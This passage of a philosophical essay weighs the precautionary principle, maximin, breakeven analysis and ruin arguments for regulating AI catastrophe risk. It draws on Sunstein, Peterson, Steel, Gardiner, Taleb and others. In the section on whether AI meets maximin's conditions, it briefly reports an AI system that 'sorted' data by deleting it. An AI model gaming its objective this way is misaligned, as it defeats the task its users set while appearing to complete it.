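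Comparing how bad and how likely the two dangers are may give good reasons to prefer a moratorium, but the strong form of the principle does not call for that comparison. An AI disaster might kill everyone, and most pandemics would not. The route to harm from a moratorium is also longer, because a pandemic has to arrive, the missing model has to be one that would have helped, and no other remedy can be good enough. Sunstein discusses the same kind of argument about climate change, where some people argue that warming is far more dangerous than the effects of cutting emissions. He regards this as a sensible revision of the principle, not as a defence of the strong form.

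### Why the strong form still seems to guide people

Sunstein argues that many people and governments have found the strong form useful, even if it forbids everything, because they notice only some of the risks. Anyone considering a single danger can easily tell what the rule requires, and he describes five habits of mind that lead people to overlook the other dangers.

The *availability heuristic* leads people to judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind. Air travel worries the public much more than heat waves do, partly because people remember crashes. *Loss aversion* means that people dislike losing something more than they like gaining its equivalent. In the moratorium case, an AI disaster would take away what people have now, whereas nobody would miss the vaccine because nobody has received it yet.

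*Probability neglect* is the tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is. Sunstein cites an experiment in which participants faced either a painful electric shock or a financial penalty, and their decisions depended more on which one they faced than on how likely it was. He also cites the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, when people took many more precautions than the risk justified. Some of these precautions, including extra driving, probably increased their danger.

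Many people also believe that *nature is benevolent*, so they are more suspicious of new technology than of natural processes. That belief would favour a moratorium, since AI is artificial and most pandemics begin in nature. Finally, people overlook the side effects of a rule. Sunstein calls this *system neglect* and considers it the most common of the five. He thinks it helps explain why experts and the public disagree about risks, because experts more often look at the benefits of a practice as well as its harms.

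This explains how people could miss the contradiction, but it does not show that any particular precaution is a mistake. The same habits can make people take too few precautions. Sunstein himself mentions unrealistic optimism and officials who ignore distant risks. Nobody can remember an AI catastrophe, so the availability heuristic tends to make one seem less likely than it is. Considering only a moratorium's drawbacks is as narrow as considering only the danger of AI.

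### Peterson's theorem

The philosopher Martin Peterson also called the principle incoherent, but for a different reason. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, proved that a minimal version of it is logically inconsistent with three conditions that he thinks any rational decision-maker should accept. His framework does not need numerical probabilities. It needs only rankings of outcomes by how good and how likely they are, with a cut-off below which an outcome counts as "fatal". Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, restates the four conditions informally:

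- *Precaution*: if two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, prefer the one that is less likely to do so.
- *Dominance*: if one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, and better in some case, prefer it.
- *Total order*: any two options can be compared, and the preferences fit together, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Archimedes*: if a good non-fatal outcome becomes less likely and a worse non-fatal outcome more likely, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.

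The conflict is mainly between Precaution and Archimedes. The following example compares two hypothetical policies on releasing AI models, using invented percentages.

| | Large benefit | Small benefit | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Policy B | 30% | 69.2% | 0.8% |

If we change policy A to make a large benefit less likely and a small one more likely, the policy gets worse. By Archimedes, some lower risk of catastrophe must exactly compensate for this. Suppose it is 0.8%, which gives us policy B. A and B are then equally good. But by Precaution, we should prefer B, because it is less likely to end in catastrophe. B cannot be both exactly as good as A and better than A, so we have to give up one of the conditions. Peterson gives up Precaution, since he regards the other three as fundamental to rational choice.

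The most refined version in the 2006 paper is milder and applies only if the risks are not negligible and one option is "sufficiently" more likely than the other to be fatal. These conditions do not help if the gap between 1% and 0.8% counts as sufficient.

Peterson's Precaution does not lead to paralysis, because it compares options instead of forbidding every option that carries a risk. If a moratorium is less likely than continued training to end in an equally bad catastrophe, Precaution recommends the moratorium. Peterson objects that it does so no matter how much people would have to give up for a small reduction in risk.

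### Boyer-Kassem's reply

In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Thomas Boyer-Kassem (2017) accepts that the proof is valid but rejects its premises. He observes that Archimedes, unlike Dominance and Total order, is not a standard condition of decision theory, and that Peterson introduced it for this theorem. People who accept the precautionary principle, at least as Peterson understands it, believe that some outcomes are so bad that no benefit can compensate for them. Archimedes assumes the opposite, so they have no reason to accept it and are not contradicting themselves.

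This seems right, and it changes what the theorem means. In a second paper, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), Boyer-Kassem reports that Peterson acknowledges the tension between the Archimedes condition and the idea behind precaution. Boyer-Kassem concludes that the theorem shows where the principle departs from cost–benefit analysis, and that choosing between them is a question of values, not of rationality. Peterson defends his claim in his reply to the first paper, *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), where he maintains that he can answer every objection.

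Without Archimedes, a supporter of precaution may still have to choose policy B over policy A because B's risk of catastrophe is slightly lower, even if A would bring enormously greater benefits. This consequence is unattractive, and few people live that way. Peterson gives the example of a 2006 London drug trial that left six healthy volunteers critically ill. He thinks the researchers should have been more careful, by giving the drug to one volunteer at a time, but that trials should continue because nobody can learn whether drugs are safe and effective without them. Refusing to accept any added risk of catastrophe, whatever the benefits, is easier to defend when the catastrophe is human extinction.

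Boyer-Kassem adds that some values may not be comparable, since it may be unfair to balance one group's economic gain against the deaths of others. This is a reasonable objection to trading lives for profits, but it helps little with the moratorium, where lives are at stake on both sides.

He also argues that Peterson has described precaution badly, because the 2006 version takes into account only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. In his example, a repair team can approach a leak at a nuclear plant in two ways. The first would kill the team in any of nine situations, each with a probability of 5%, and the second in only one, with a probability of 15%. The second is safer, because the total risk of death is 15% rather than 45%. But under Peterson's rule the team would choose the first, because 5% is less than 15%.

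Peterson answers that it is better to describe the nine situations as one, and that some traditional decision rules also give different results when the same problem is described differently. Boyer-Kassem replies that the nine situations may differ in important ways (each might involve a different device exploding) and that Peterson has not said when to merge them. Boyer-Kassem is right that no supporter of precaution would choose the first method. But adding up the fatal outcomes doesn't remove the conflict with Archimedes, because the example of the two release policies has only one fatal outcome.

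His remaining objection is that the theorem requires a list of possible outcomes, whereas many writers think precaution matters most under ignorance, when nobody can make one. They cite the unforeseen damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. Peterson replied that the theorem depends only on whether outcomes could be ranked with more information, not on what the decision-maker knows at the time. Boyer-Kassem largely accepts this, except for outcomes that nobody could compare however much they knew.

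### Attempts to repair the principle

Many defenders say that Sunstein attacks a version of the principle that nobody holds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall objects that the paralysis argument depends on the hidden assumptions that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most formulations apply only to severe dangers, and in many historical cases one of the two risks was clearly worse.

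This reply works for arsenic if the principle applies only to threats of at least 50 deaths a year. The old limit threatens more than 100 lives a year and the new one about 30, so the strong form recommends the new limit without contradiction. The reply does not work for the moratorium if the threshold is a million deaths, because a pandemic or an AI disaster might exceed that. Sunstein's argument therefore refutes the strong form only where both options could cause harm above the threshold, which is quite likely with a general-purpose technology that people use in both medicine and weapons research.

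A minimum standard of evidence has the same weakness. The philosopher Per Sandin and several colleagues, including Peterson, suggested such a standard in a 2002 reply to common criticisms of the principle. It stops far-fetched dangers from triggering a ban. But as Steel points out, the contradiction returns whenever the evidence of harm from the precaution also meets the standard.

In later work, Sandin argued that a measure is precautionary only with respect to a particular danger. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics before an operation takes a precaution against infection, even though overuse of antibiotics can produce resistant bacteria. On this view, a moratorium is a precaution against an AI disaster, whatever its effect on vaccine research. This describes well how people use the word "precaution", but, as Steel says, it gives no reason to ignore resistant bacteria when setting a policy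 for all patients.

Steel also considers a more generous reading of Sandin, in which the problem comes from how we frame the decision. Prescribing antibiotics might be right for one patient but wrong as a general practice, and any decision rule can give different answers to those two questions. Sunstein's objection is harder to dismiss because the strong form of the principle gives contradictory answers to the same question.

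Sandin also suggests doing what a cautious person would do. This avoids paralysis, because a cautious person would hardly try to ban something and permit it at the same time. The rule is useful where people agree about what caution requires, for instance because earlier regulations failed in a similar way. But cautious people disagree about an AI moratorium, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Sandin does not specify when the rule applies.

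Other defenders say that a principle, unlike a rule, states a general obligation that governments have to turn into specific laws. *Regulating scientific and technological uncertainty*, which applies the precautionary principle to AI in human genomics, takes this view. It treats precaution as a guide that should favour human health when there is doubt, not as a definitive decision-making tool. That is a sensible way to think about principles, but it doesn't settle which option to choose when both threaten human health.

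### Steel's two requirements

Steel's solution is more precise. He lets the level of harm, the standard of evidence and the remedy vary from case to case, but adds two requirements to keep the response proportionate to the threat. *Consistency* requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* requires a government to prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

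Under one version he favours, the government should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if a scientifically plausible mechanism could lead from it to a catastrophe. Suppose that one plausible mechanism leads from AI training to an AI disaster, and another leads from a moratorium on training to a catastrophic pandemic. The moratorium then fails the consistency test, because the same version of the principle both recommends and condemns it.

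The government could instead require tests before a developer releases a powerful model, with a fast exemption during a health emergency. That requirement passes if no plausible mechanism leads from it to a catastrophe. It may also be cheaper than a moratorium. The test of a plausible mechanism improves on the strong form because it rules out only some precautions.

A supporter of the moratorium can respond by raising the level of harm that triggers the principle. If it applies only to human extinction, training might still qualify while the loss of a vaccine might not, and the moratorium would pass the consistency test. Someone else could require a demonstrated mechanism, in which case neither danger would qualify. Steel's requirements ensure that each version is consistent, but people can still choose versions with very different results. Boyer-Kassem's generally admiring *Review of the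 book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2019) makes the similar point that Steel has not provided a rule that governments can apply without discussion and value judgements.

To judge efficiency, a policymaker has to know how well each measure works as well as what it costs. A cheap test that would miss most dangerous models is not obviously better than an expensive restriction that would prevent a disaster.

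Steel argues separately for leaning towards precaution. He claims environmental history contains many long and expensive delays but relatively few rushes into unnecessary and seriously harmful regulation. If governments tend to err in one direction, a principle that pushes them the other way can correct the bias. According to the review, this history supports a narrower principle than the one Steel defends, since it concerns catastrophic threats to health and the environment. That narrower principle might cover an AI-designed pathogen, but the history of pollution doesn't show whether governments are also biased towards delay over AI in general.

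### Whether the weak form is trivial

Sunstein's argument does not apply to the weak form, which only rules out one excuse for delay. It forbids no activity, so it cannot forbid every option.

Critics reply that the weak form of the principle is too weak to matter. By 2005 Sunstein was calling it trivial, on the grounds that everyone already complies with it. Peterson calls the principle as a whole either empty or unreasonable, arguing that its supporters seldom commit to a precise formulation and that the precise ones conflict with rational choice. Together, these criticisms leave supporters to choose between a weak principle that adds nothing new and a strong one that contradicts itself.

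However, the claim that everyone complies with the weak form is false, and Sunstein's own 2002 article contains evidence against it. He wrote that scientific doubt had weakened the public health campaign against tobacco, and that well-organised private groups sometimes demand conclusive proof of harm before accepting regulation. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm. Because people sometimes break the weak form, it is not trivial, even if nobody would openly defend breaking it.

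The weak form is still a narrow rule. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* notes that a principle of this kind only rejects the demand for certainty about a threat, and gives no method for weighing costs against benefits. This limits its use in the debate over AI, where few serious critics demand certainty. Newsom didn't when he vetoed SB 1047, and neither did Bommasani and colleagues when they asked for a high standard of evidence. Someone who thinks they asked for too much needs an argument about how much evidence is enough, which the weak form doesn't supply.

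Steel keeps the weak form from being trivial by treating it as a test for decision rules. Under this test, governments should avoid any rule that leaves them unable to act against a serious threat because the science is uncertain. A cost–benefit analysis that cannot begin without numerical probabilities would fail when none are available. A policy of ignoring extinction risk from AI until somebody produced a reliable probability would also fail if nobody can produce one, as Narayanan and Kapoor have argued, though they do not recommend that policy. The test still leaves open which measure to take.

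### What a policymaker still needs to know

The strong form fails as a general rule for AI because many restrictions could themselves plausibly cause serious harm. Several narrower versions withstand the objection. Peterson himself accepts one about beliefs rather than actions, under which people assessing a risk should try harder to avoid missing a real danger than to avoid raising a false alarm. He does not think they should presume a technology dangerous until someone proves it safe, because anyone who claims that it is dangerous or safe has to support that claim.

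| Version | What it asks for | What a policymaker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Weak form | No delay merely because the science is uncertain | Whether the measure is cost-effective |
| Strong form with a high threshold of harm | A halt where only the activity could cause harm that severe | The worst plausible effects of the halt as well as of the activity |
| Peterson's Precaution | The option less likely to end in catastrophe | Which option that is, and whether any benefit could justify a higher risk |
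| Steel's version | The least costly precaution that passes the consistency test | Plausible routes to harm from each measure, and how well each works |
| Peterson's rule for beliefs | More effort to avoid misses than false alarms | How much worse a miss would be |

Every version of the precautionary principle that recommends a particular measure requires some knowledge of what that measure would do. A minister who wants a moratorium has to study the dangers of AI, but also whether vaccine researchers could manage with existing models and, if they could not, how quickly the government could lift the moratorium.

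A policymaker can sometimes choose without exact probabilities, knowing only that one option could lead to extinction and the other could not, or that one is more likely to do so. The choice is hardest when both options could end in catastrophe and nobody can say which is more likely to. Stephen Gardiner's version of the principle and Sunstein's own, in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), address catastrophes without known probabilities by looking at the worst case, and their advice is clearest when only one option could end in catastrophe.

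## Planning for the worst case when no probability can be given

A government that cannot estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe can still compare the worst outcomes of its policy options. The best-known rule for this is maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, called it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to make people worse off. But he thinks it can make sense when nobody can assign probabilities, if avoiding the worst case does not cost too much or sacrifice very large gains. Much of the argument about AI depends on whether precautionary policies meet those conditions.

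### When a range is enough

Regulators do not need maximin if they know enough to find the point at which a measure's benefits equal its costs. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends this method, called breakeven analysis, when uncertainty is bounded. The cybersecurity rule he discusses passes the test because even its lowest benefit exceeds its cost.

The same method works for probabilities. Suppose a safety rule costs $2 billion and would prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The rule breaks even if the probability of the disaster is 0.2%. A regulator who is confident that the probability is between 1% and 5% should adopt the rule, and one who is confident that it is below 0.1% should not. But if the range is 0.01% to 5%, it includes the breakeven point, so the method can't be used to decide.

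Sunstein's harder example is a technology whose costs might be anything from zero to $900 billion, or far more if it wipes out humanity, and whose benefits are just as uncertain. One traditional solution is to treat every outcome as equally likely. Sunstein rejects this as arbitrary, since nobody has any reason to think they are. The probabilities also depend on how we list the outcomes. Someone who lists "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" gets a 50% chance of catastrophe, while someone who splits "no catastrophe" into stagnation, modest benefits and great benefits gets 25%. Regulators could wait for more information, but the same lack of information makes it hard to say what society would lose by waiting.

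### Rawls's three conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates maximin with a choice between two offers. If you accept offer A, you will either receive $100 or be shot. If you accept offer B, you will receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B, and almost everyone would agree if the odds were unknown. But if the chance of being shot were one in ten million and offer B nearly always brought the slap, a sensible person might prefer A.

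John Rawls made the rule famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he used it to argue about which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He did not recommend it for ordinary decisions. He thought it was plausible when three conditions hold:

- *No reliable probabilities*: the person choosing cannot say how likely the outcomes are, or has good reason to distrust any estimate.
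- *Little concern for extra gains*: the person cares very little, if at all, about anything above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- *Unacceptable outcomes*: the other options could end in a way that the person could hardly accept.

Gardiner's example fits these conditions well, since hardly anyone would risk being shot for an extra $50. Rawls thought the conditions support maximin best when they hold together, and he called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances.

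In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), Gardiner argues that a government should take precautions against the worst case when all three conditions hold. He adds that the threat must be credible, so an outcome that people can dismiss as unrealistic does not count. This rule is much narrower than the strong form of the precautionary principle, which ignores the downsides of a restriction.

Gardiner thinks climate change meets the conditions because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. But people may still care a lot about a cost they can manage. Sunstein thinks it implausible that governments could be nearly indifferent to higher energy prices, unemployment and poverty. By counting climate change, Gardiner in effect relaxes Rawls's condition about gains, which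 makes the principle more useful but harder to justify.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, questions whether his principle captures people's intuitions about precaution even in his main environmental cases. It proposes that several separate practices from navigation capture them better. This is a problem for anyone who wants to define precaution, but a government could still have good reason to follow Gardiner's rule in the cases it fits.

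### Three objections to maximin

Critics have called the principle trivial, because a society that could remove an unknown danger of catastrophe for $1 would obviously pay and would not need a theory to justify it. Sunstein largely accepts this. Serious disputes are about expensive precautions, which usually fail the condition about gains. Anyone who still supports one has to drop that condition and explain why people should give up things they value to avoid a danger of unknown size. Some writers have made that case for environmental precautions, but Sunstein does not find it obviously right.

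Economists also objected to Rawls that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Given a choice between a 99.9999% chance of a wonderful life with a tiny chance of a terrible one, and the certainty of a nearly terrible life, maximin requires choosing the second. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) gives a more realistic example of a new heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives, but with a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger. Maximin would keep the drug off the market.

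Sunstein replies that these examples include probabilities, whereas he is defending maximin for cases that have none. This reply is fair but limited, because he concedes that the objection could work under bounded uncertainty. If regulators know that a terrible outcome has a probability between 0.02% and 0.05%, an unqualified maximin rule could still require them to eliminate the risk at enormous expense.

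Other critics deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. The economist Milton Friedman argued that we can treat people as if they gave a probability to every event, because their choices reveal one. Someone who crosses a road must think that the chance of being hit is small. Phillips-Robins applies this to government, arguing that a policymaker who does nothing about a danger has also made a bet, and that a bad bet leaves society worse off. He concludes that unquantifiable uncertainty is an incoherent idea in practical policymaking, and that officials should try to make better estimates.

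Sunstein answers that a choice shows what someone believes, not whether they have any basis for the belief. An observer could also infer probabilities from the decisions his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. He also imagines an urn with 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions. If a blue ball wins you $1,000 and a green one costs you $1,000, your willingness to draw a ball does not reveal how many are blue.

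Choices also reveal less about a government's beliefs than Friedman suggests. If a government rejects a $1 billion measure against a possible loss of $1 trillion, it acts as if the measure would reduce the probability of that loss by less than 0.1 percentage points. That is consistent with many beliefs. Phillips-Robins is right that nobody can avoid the bet, and making a government state its bet is useful. But doing so does not supply the better estimates he wants, and Narayanan and Kapoor's work gives reason to doubt that anyone can produce them for extinction by AI.

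Sunstein agrees that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, but answers that people are living with some cases of it now. The boundary between such uncertainty and risk is also gradual. He notes that knowing only that a probability lies between 1% and 99% is almost as uninformative as having no probability.

### What maximin gives up

Even without probabilities, we can often compare how good or bad the outcomes of each option could be. In Sunstein's example, one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst outcome of −5, while another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin selects the first, since −5 is better than −6. That is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is between life and death, but it seems foolish if the difference is a minor inconvenience and 15 is much better than 10.

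A breakeven calculation shows how much the size of the worst outcome matters. The table includes Sunstein's two options, a variation with a much worse outcome, and his example of a technology that might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million. The calculation assumes that each option has only two possible outcomes, that the worse one is equally likely under both options, and that banning the technology gains and loses nothing.

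| Options (best, worst) | Maximin selects | Probability of the worst outcome above which that choice is better on average |
|---|---|---|
| (10, −5) or (15, −6) | (10, −5) | 83% |
| (10, −5) or (15, −60) | (10, −5) | 8% |
| Ban the technology, or allow it ($2 billion, −$10 million) | Ban | 99.5% |

The ban is probably a mistake, and we can see this without a precise probability. The choice in the second row is much easier to defend. Sunstein concludes that regulators can do a rough cost–benefit analysis of whether to use maximin if they can estimate roughly how much worse one outcome is than another. If two options have similar worst outcomes and one has a far better best outcome, he would consider the opposite rule, maximax, which selects the option with the best possible outcome.

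Following maximin can also exhaust a budget. Sunstein imagines a society that faces ten, twenty or a thousand possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities, and an equal number of hazards that are bad or extremely bad but not catastrophic. Some of these lesser hazards have a 90% chance of occurring. The society could eliminate any hazard, but at a high price. If it follows maximin, it will spend its money on the possible catastrophes and may have nothing left for the highly likely harms.

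The result is even stranger when the society cannot afford to prevent every catastrophe. Suppose there are ten, all equally bad, and it can afford to prevent four. Preventing four would leave the worst case as bad as before, so maximin gives the society no reason to prevent any. Phillips-Robins makes a similar point about pandemics. Many policies would make a terrible pandemic less likely, but none would rule one out, so a policymaker who looks only at the worst case cannot choose between them.

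A rule less extreme than maximin gives bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the good ones. Buchak (2019) argues in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* that reasonable people can differ in how much weight they give to worse outcomes, even when they agree about the probabilities. Suppose one option yields either 10 or −5 and another yields either 15 or −60, with a 5% chance of the worse outcome in each case. The second option has the higher average, 11.25 compared with 9.25. In one of Buchak's examples, a cautious person squares the probability of the better outcome, which reduces its weight from 95% to about 90%. The first option then scores about 8.5 and the second about 7.7, so the cautious person chooses the first. If the second option's better outcome rose from 15 to 17, its score would rise to about 9.5 and the cautious person would switch, whereas someone following maximin would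 choose the first option however good that outcome became.

Buchak thinks that policies affecting future people should lean heavily towards caution, because we do not know how much risk they would accept. The later *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this caution is a better basis for the precautionary principle than a dislike of unknown probabilities. However, Buchak's calculation needs probabilities, so it helps with AI only if people can agree on a rough range for them.

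### Whether AI meets the conditions

Tokson calls AI a prime example of a technology that governments should regulate by maximin. He argues that because AI's future is uncertain and most experts think it poses a substantial risk of catastrophe, meaningful regulation is better than waiting for the costs and benefits to become clearer. Maximin's condition about unacceptable outcomes is easy to meet, since hardly anyone could accept human extinction, but its other two conditions are harder to meet.

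Tokson's own reply to Narayanan and Kapoor casts some doubt on whether AI risk lacks reliable probabilities. He argues that experts can divide extinction by AI into steps, estimate the probability of each from precedents, and multiply the results. Machines already surpass people at chess and Go, which gives some basis for predicting more general abilities. Some AI systems have pursued the wrong goal, including one that "sorted" data quickly by deleting it. And humans have driven many less capable species to extinction.

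Multiplying uncertain numbers compounds their uncertainty. Suppose we put the chance of AI that surpasses humans at 50% to 90%, the chance that people then fail to align it with human goals at 10% to 50%, and the chance that this leads to extinction at 5% to 50%. The product ranges from 0.25% to 22.5%, a 90-fold difference. The precedents also vary in quality. A chess program is at least an AI system, but we can learn little about software from what happened to an island bird after rats arrived.

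If we trusted even the lower figure, Tokson would hardly need maximin. Phillips-Robins quotes the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner's estimate that human extinction would cost at least $600 trillion. At a probability of 0.25%, the expected loss is $1.5 trillion, and a law that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $150 billion, so ordinary breakeven analysis would justify quite expensive regulation. If we do not trust the figure, maximin's condition about probabilities holds, but Tokson can no longer use the figure to show that the risk is substantial. Expert opinion does not settle whether it is substantial either. Tokson cites a survey in which most AI experts gave extinction or something equivalent a probability of at least 10%, but the median among AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament was 3%.

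The main obstacle is the condition that people care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum. Sunstein says that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. In *Maximin* he describes such possible "miracles" as a mirror image of the worst case. People dying of a disease that AI might help to cure care more than a little about such gains. Tokson himself accepts that regulation might be unjustified if the lost innovation probably outweighed the harm prevented. That concession is sensible, but it departs from maximin, under which it does not matter how good the best outcomes are.

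Supporters of regulation can reply that the size of AI's benefits matters only if a measure would sacrifice them. The safety requirements in SB 1047, Tokson's example of an early law, would have left nearly all uses of AI lawful, so the bill plausibly meets the condition about gains. But it would not have removed the worst case, because a developer could write a safety plan and still lose control of its model. A lasting worldwide halt to advanced AI might remove the worst case, but it would give up most of the gains and so violate the condition that was supposed to make maximin reasonable. Maximin therefore does not straightforwardly support either measure.

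A more promising argument is that a mild law would make catastrophe less likely with acceptable downsides, which one can believe without exact figures. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) gives the example of reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to limit warming. A government might have good evidence that this would make a climate catastrophe less likely without knowing by how much.

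Stefánsson proves, however, that given some technical assumptions, precautionary rules based on such comparisons cannot avoid circular preferences if they allow for trade-offs. Suppose a government ignores any increase in catastrophic risk that is too small to matter, and approves a series of models, each slightly more capable and useful than the one before. It prefers each model to its predecessor, yet the total increase in risk may be large enough for it to prefer the first model to the final one.

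Setting a maximum acceptable level of risk avoids the circle but creates another problem. If the limit is 1% and each of twenty projects carries a separate risk of 0.1%, every project passes on its own, although together they carry a risk of about 2%. To avoid this, according to Stefánsson, the government would have to assess everything it will ever consider all at once, which nobody can do. These results suggest that regulators should track the combined risk from all AI developers instead of assessing each model in isolation, but they are no reason to abandon mild precautions.

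Despite his remarks about lost gains, Sunstein accepts strong protective measures where waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the others', the options offer similar gains, and avoiding the worst case does not cause very large losses. In harder cases, he says, no simple rule will do and people have to use their judgement. His position is consistent because he accepts strong protection without demanding the elimination of every worst case, but he does not say which measures against AI he would consider strong enough or which he thinks would cause excessive losses.

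### The ruin argument

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a stricter rule for dangers that could destroy a whole system. They compare humanity to a gambler who cannot return to the table after losing everything, a loss they call ruin. If an action might cause ruin on a global scale, they want its proponents to show with near certainty that it is safe.

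Taleb and colleagues base part of their argument on repeated risk. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but someone who takes it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of ruin, and after about 46,000 times the chance is 99%. They conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. They also argue that the harm is infinite because it lasts forever, so even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite benefit and ordinary cost–benefit analysis does not apply.

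They limit this rule to harm that is both irreversible and able to spread through the whole system. They answer the objection that crossing a road is also risky by pointing out that one pedestrian's death does not cause everyone else to die. They leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary risk management because an accident would be local, but they apply the rule to genetically modified crops, which can cross with wild plants and enter much of the food supply.

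Taleb and colleagues do not discuss AI, but it has several of the features that worry them. Developers engineer it quickly instead of letting it evolve, companies can copy it around the world, and the same model may run in thousands of connected systems. But much AI, such as a program that schedules appointments in one hospital, is as local as a small reactor and unlikely to threaten civilisation. Their rule would cover, at most, advanced general-purpose systems.

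Even for those systems, the repetition argument works only if the risk stays high enough each time. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with each generation as developers learn to control their models, the total risk never exceeds 2%. That may still be far too high, but ruin is not inevitable. If each generation is more dangerous than the last, the total risk grows faster than in the gambler's case. We can't tell from the mathematics alone which will happen.

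The claim about infinite harm has a different weakness. A world without advanced AI could also end in ruin, for example through an engineered pandemic that AI might have helped to stop. If both policies carry some chance of an infinite loss, we can't choose between them by multiplying by infinity, and have to compare the probabilities of ruin instead. Taleb and colleagues put the risk from ordinary natural variation at practically zero, because life has survived trillions of variations over three billion years. But that record gives no reassurance about engineered pandemics or nuclear war.

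Phillips-Robins also thinks it implausible to treat extinction as infinitely bad, since people accept small risks to their own lives for other things. If the loss is finite, the value of removing a risk falls with its probability. At Posner's minimum of $600 trillion, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth $600 million, and removing a one-in-a-billion chance is worth $600,000. Phillips-Robins admits that any such figure is somewhat arbitrary, and many estimates are much higher.

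Taleb and colleagues argue more convincingly that someone who distrusts scientific models should be more cautious, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. This assumes that the expected benefit stays the same, which it may not. Still, it is a good answer to anyone who thinks poor forecasts of AI risk justify less caution.

Taleb and colleagues also make it very hard for experience to count in favour of a technology. They hold that a change affecting a whole system needs a very long history before the absence of harm carries any weight. Sunstein remarked in 2024 that genetically modified crops look badly out of date as a case for maximin. Taleb and colleagues could reply that ruin may still come, but then they need to say how many years without it would change their minds.

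### How low the bar should be

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price defends a more modest principle, that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on the harms AI was already causing. Price argued that people who dismiss doomsday need very strong evidence because the harm from a mistake would be so great, though he did not claim that doomsday was likely.

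Price uses the Challenger disaster to show how badly institutions can handle such warnings. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but its engineers estimated the risk at about one in 100. The day before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. Price acknowledges that the analogy with AI is imperfect, because these engineers had designed the parts in question. They also had data and a known mechanism, so their warning was much more concrete than most warnings about human extinction.

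For AI, Price suggests a standard based on aviation. With about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one accident per ten million flights. He offers one in ten million as a very crude upper limit on the risk from AI that could threaten the species, but he does not say whether it applies to each model, each year or the whole history of AI. Airlines can measure their accident rate by counting accidents and flights, whereas nobody can show that the chance of human extinction is below one in ten million. If regulators made that figure a condition for releasing a model, they would in effect impose the strong form of the precautionary principle.

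A low enough bar would also let anyone block a policy by inventing a catastrophe, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Phillips-Robins gives the example of particle accelerators, which some scientists suggested had a tiny chance of creating an object that would collapse the Earth into a dense sphere. If extinction is bad enough, this suggestion alone might seem to justify banning accelerators.

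Gardiner's requirement that threats be credible is meant to prevent this. Governments would first ask whether there are good grounds for taking a threat seriously, and only then demand less evidence for threats that could do more harm. Without that first step, people could make up for a lack of evidence by describing a bigger disaster. Taleb and colleagues instead reject the Loch Ness monster as a counterexample because its harm would be confined to the lake, but that reasoning does not rule out an imaginary monster that could destroy the world.

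Phillips-Robins objects that setting any threshold of plausibility requires probabilities. A 0.01% risk of an accident at a nuclear plant might be acceptable, he says, while a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory might not. A regulator needs probability estimates to set the right threshold for each, and could then use those estimates for ordinary cost–benefit analysis. Sunstein similarly notes that we can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic only if we know that its probability is trivial.

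The objection shows that a threshold needs some judgement about probability, but not that it needs a precise one. A doctor may know that a patient's chest pain deserves an urgent test without knowing whether the chance of a heart attack is 2% or 20%. A regulator can likewise judge a threat credible because it has a plausible mechanism and some supporting evidence. That judgement sets a rough lower limit on the probability, which may be enough to justify a cheap measure but not an expensive one.

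Phillips-Robins also answers invented catastrophes by arguing that we should become more suspicious as claims become more extravagant. Someone who says that a project will save ten lives may well be right, but a claim that it will save billions suggests a mistake in the calculation. If our confidence falls faster than the promised benefit rises, the most extravagant claims should count the least. He would also require officials who rely on a tiny probability of an enormous loss to explain their case convincingly in words as well as numbers. This would not exclude every bad argument, and he admits that philosophers have no fully satisfactory way to decide when small chances of huge outcomes should stop counting.

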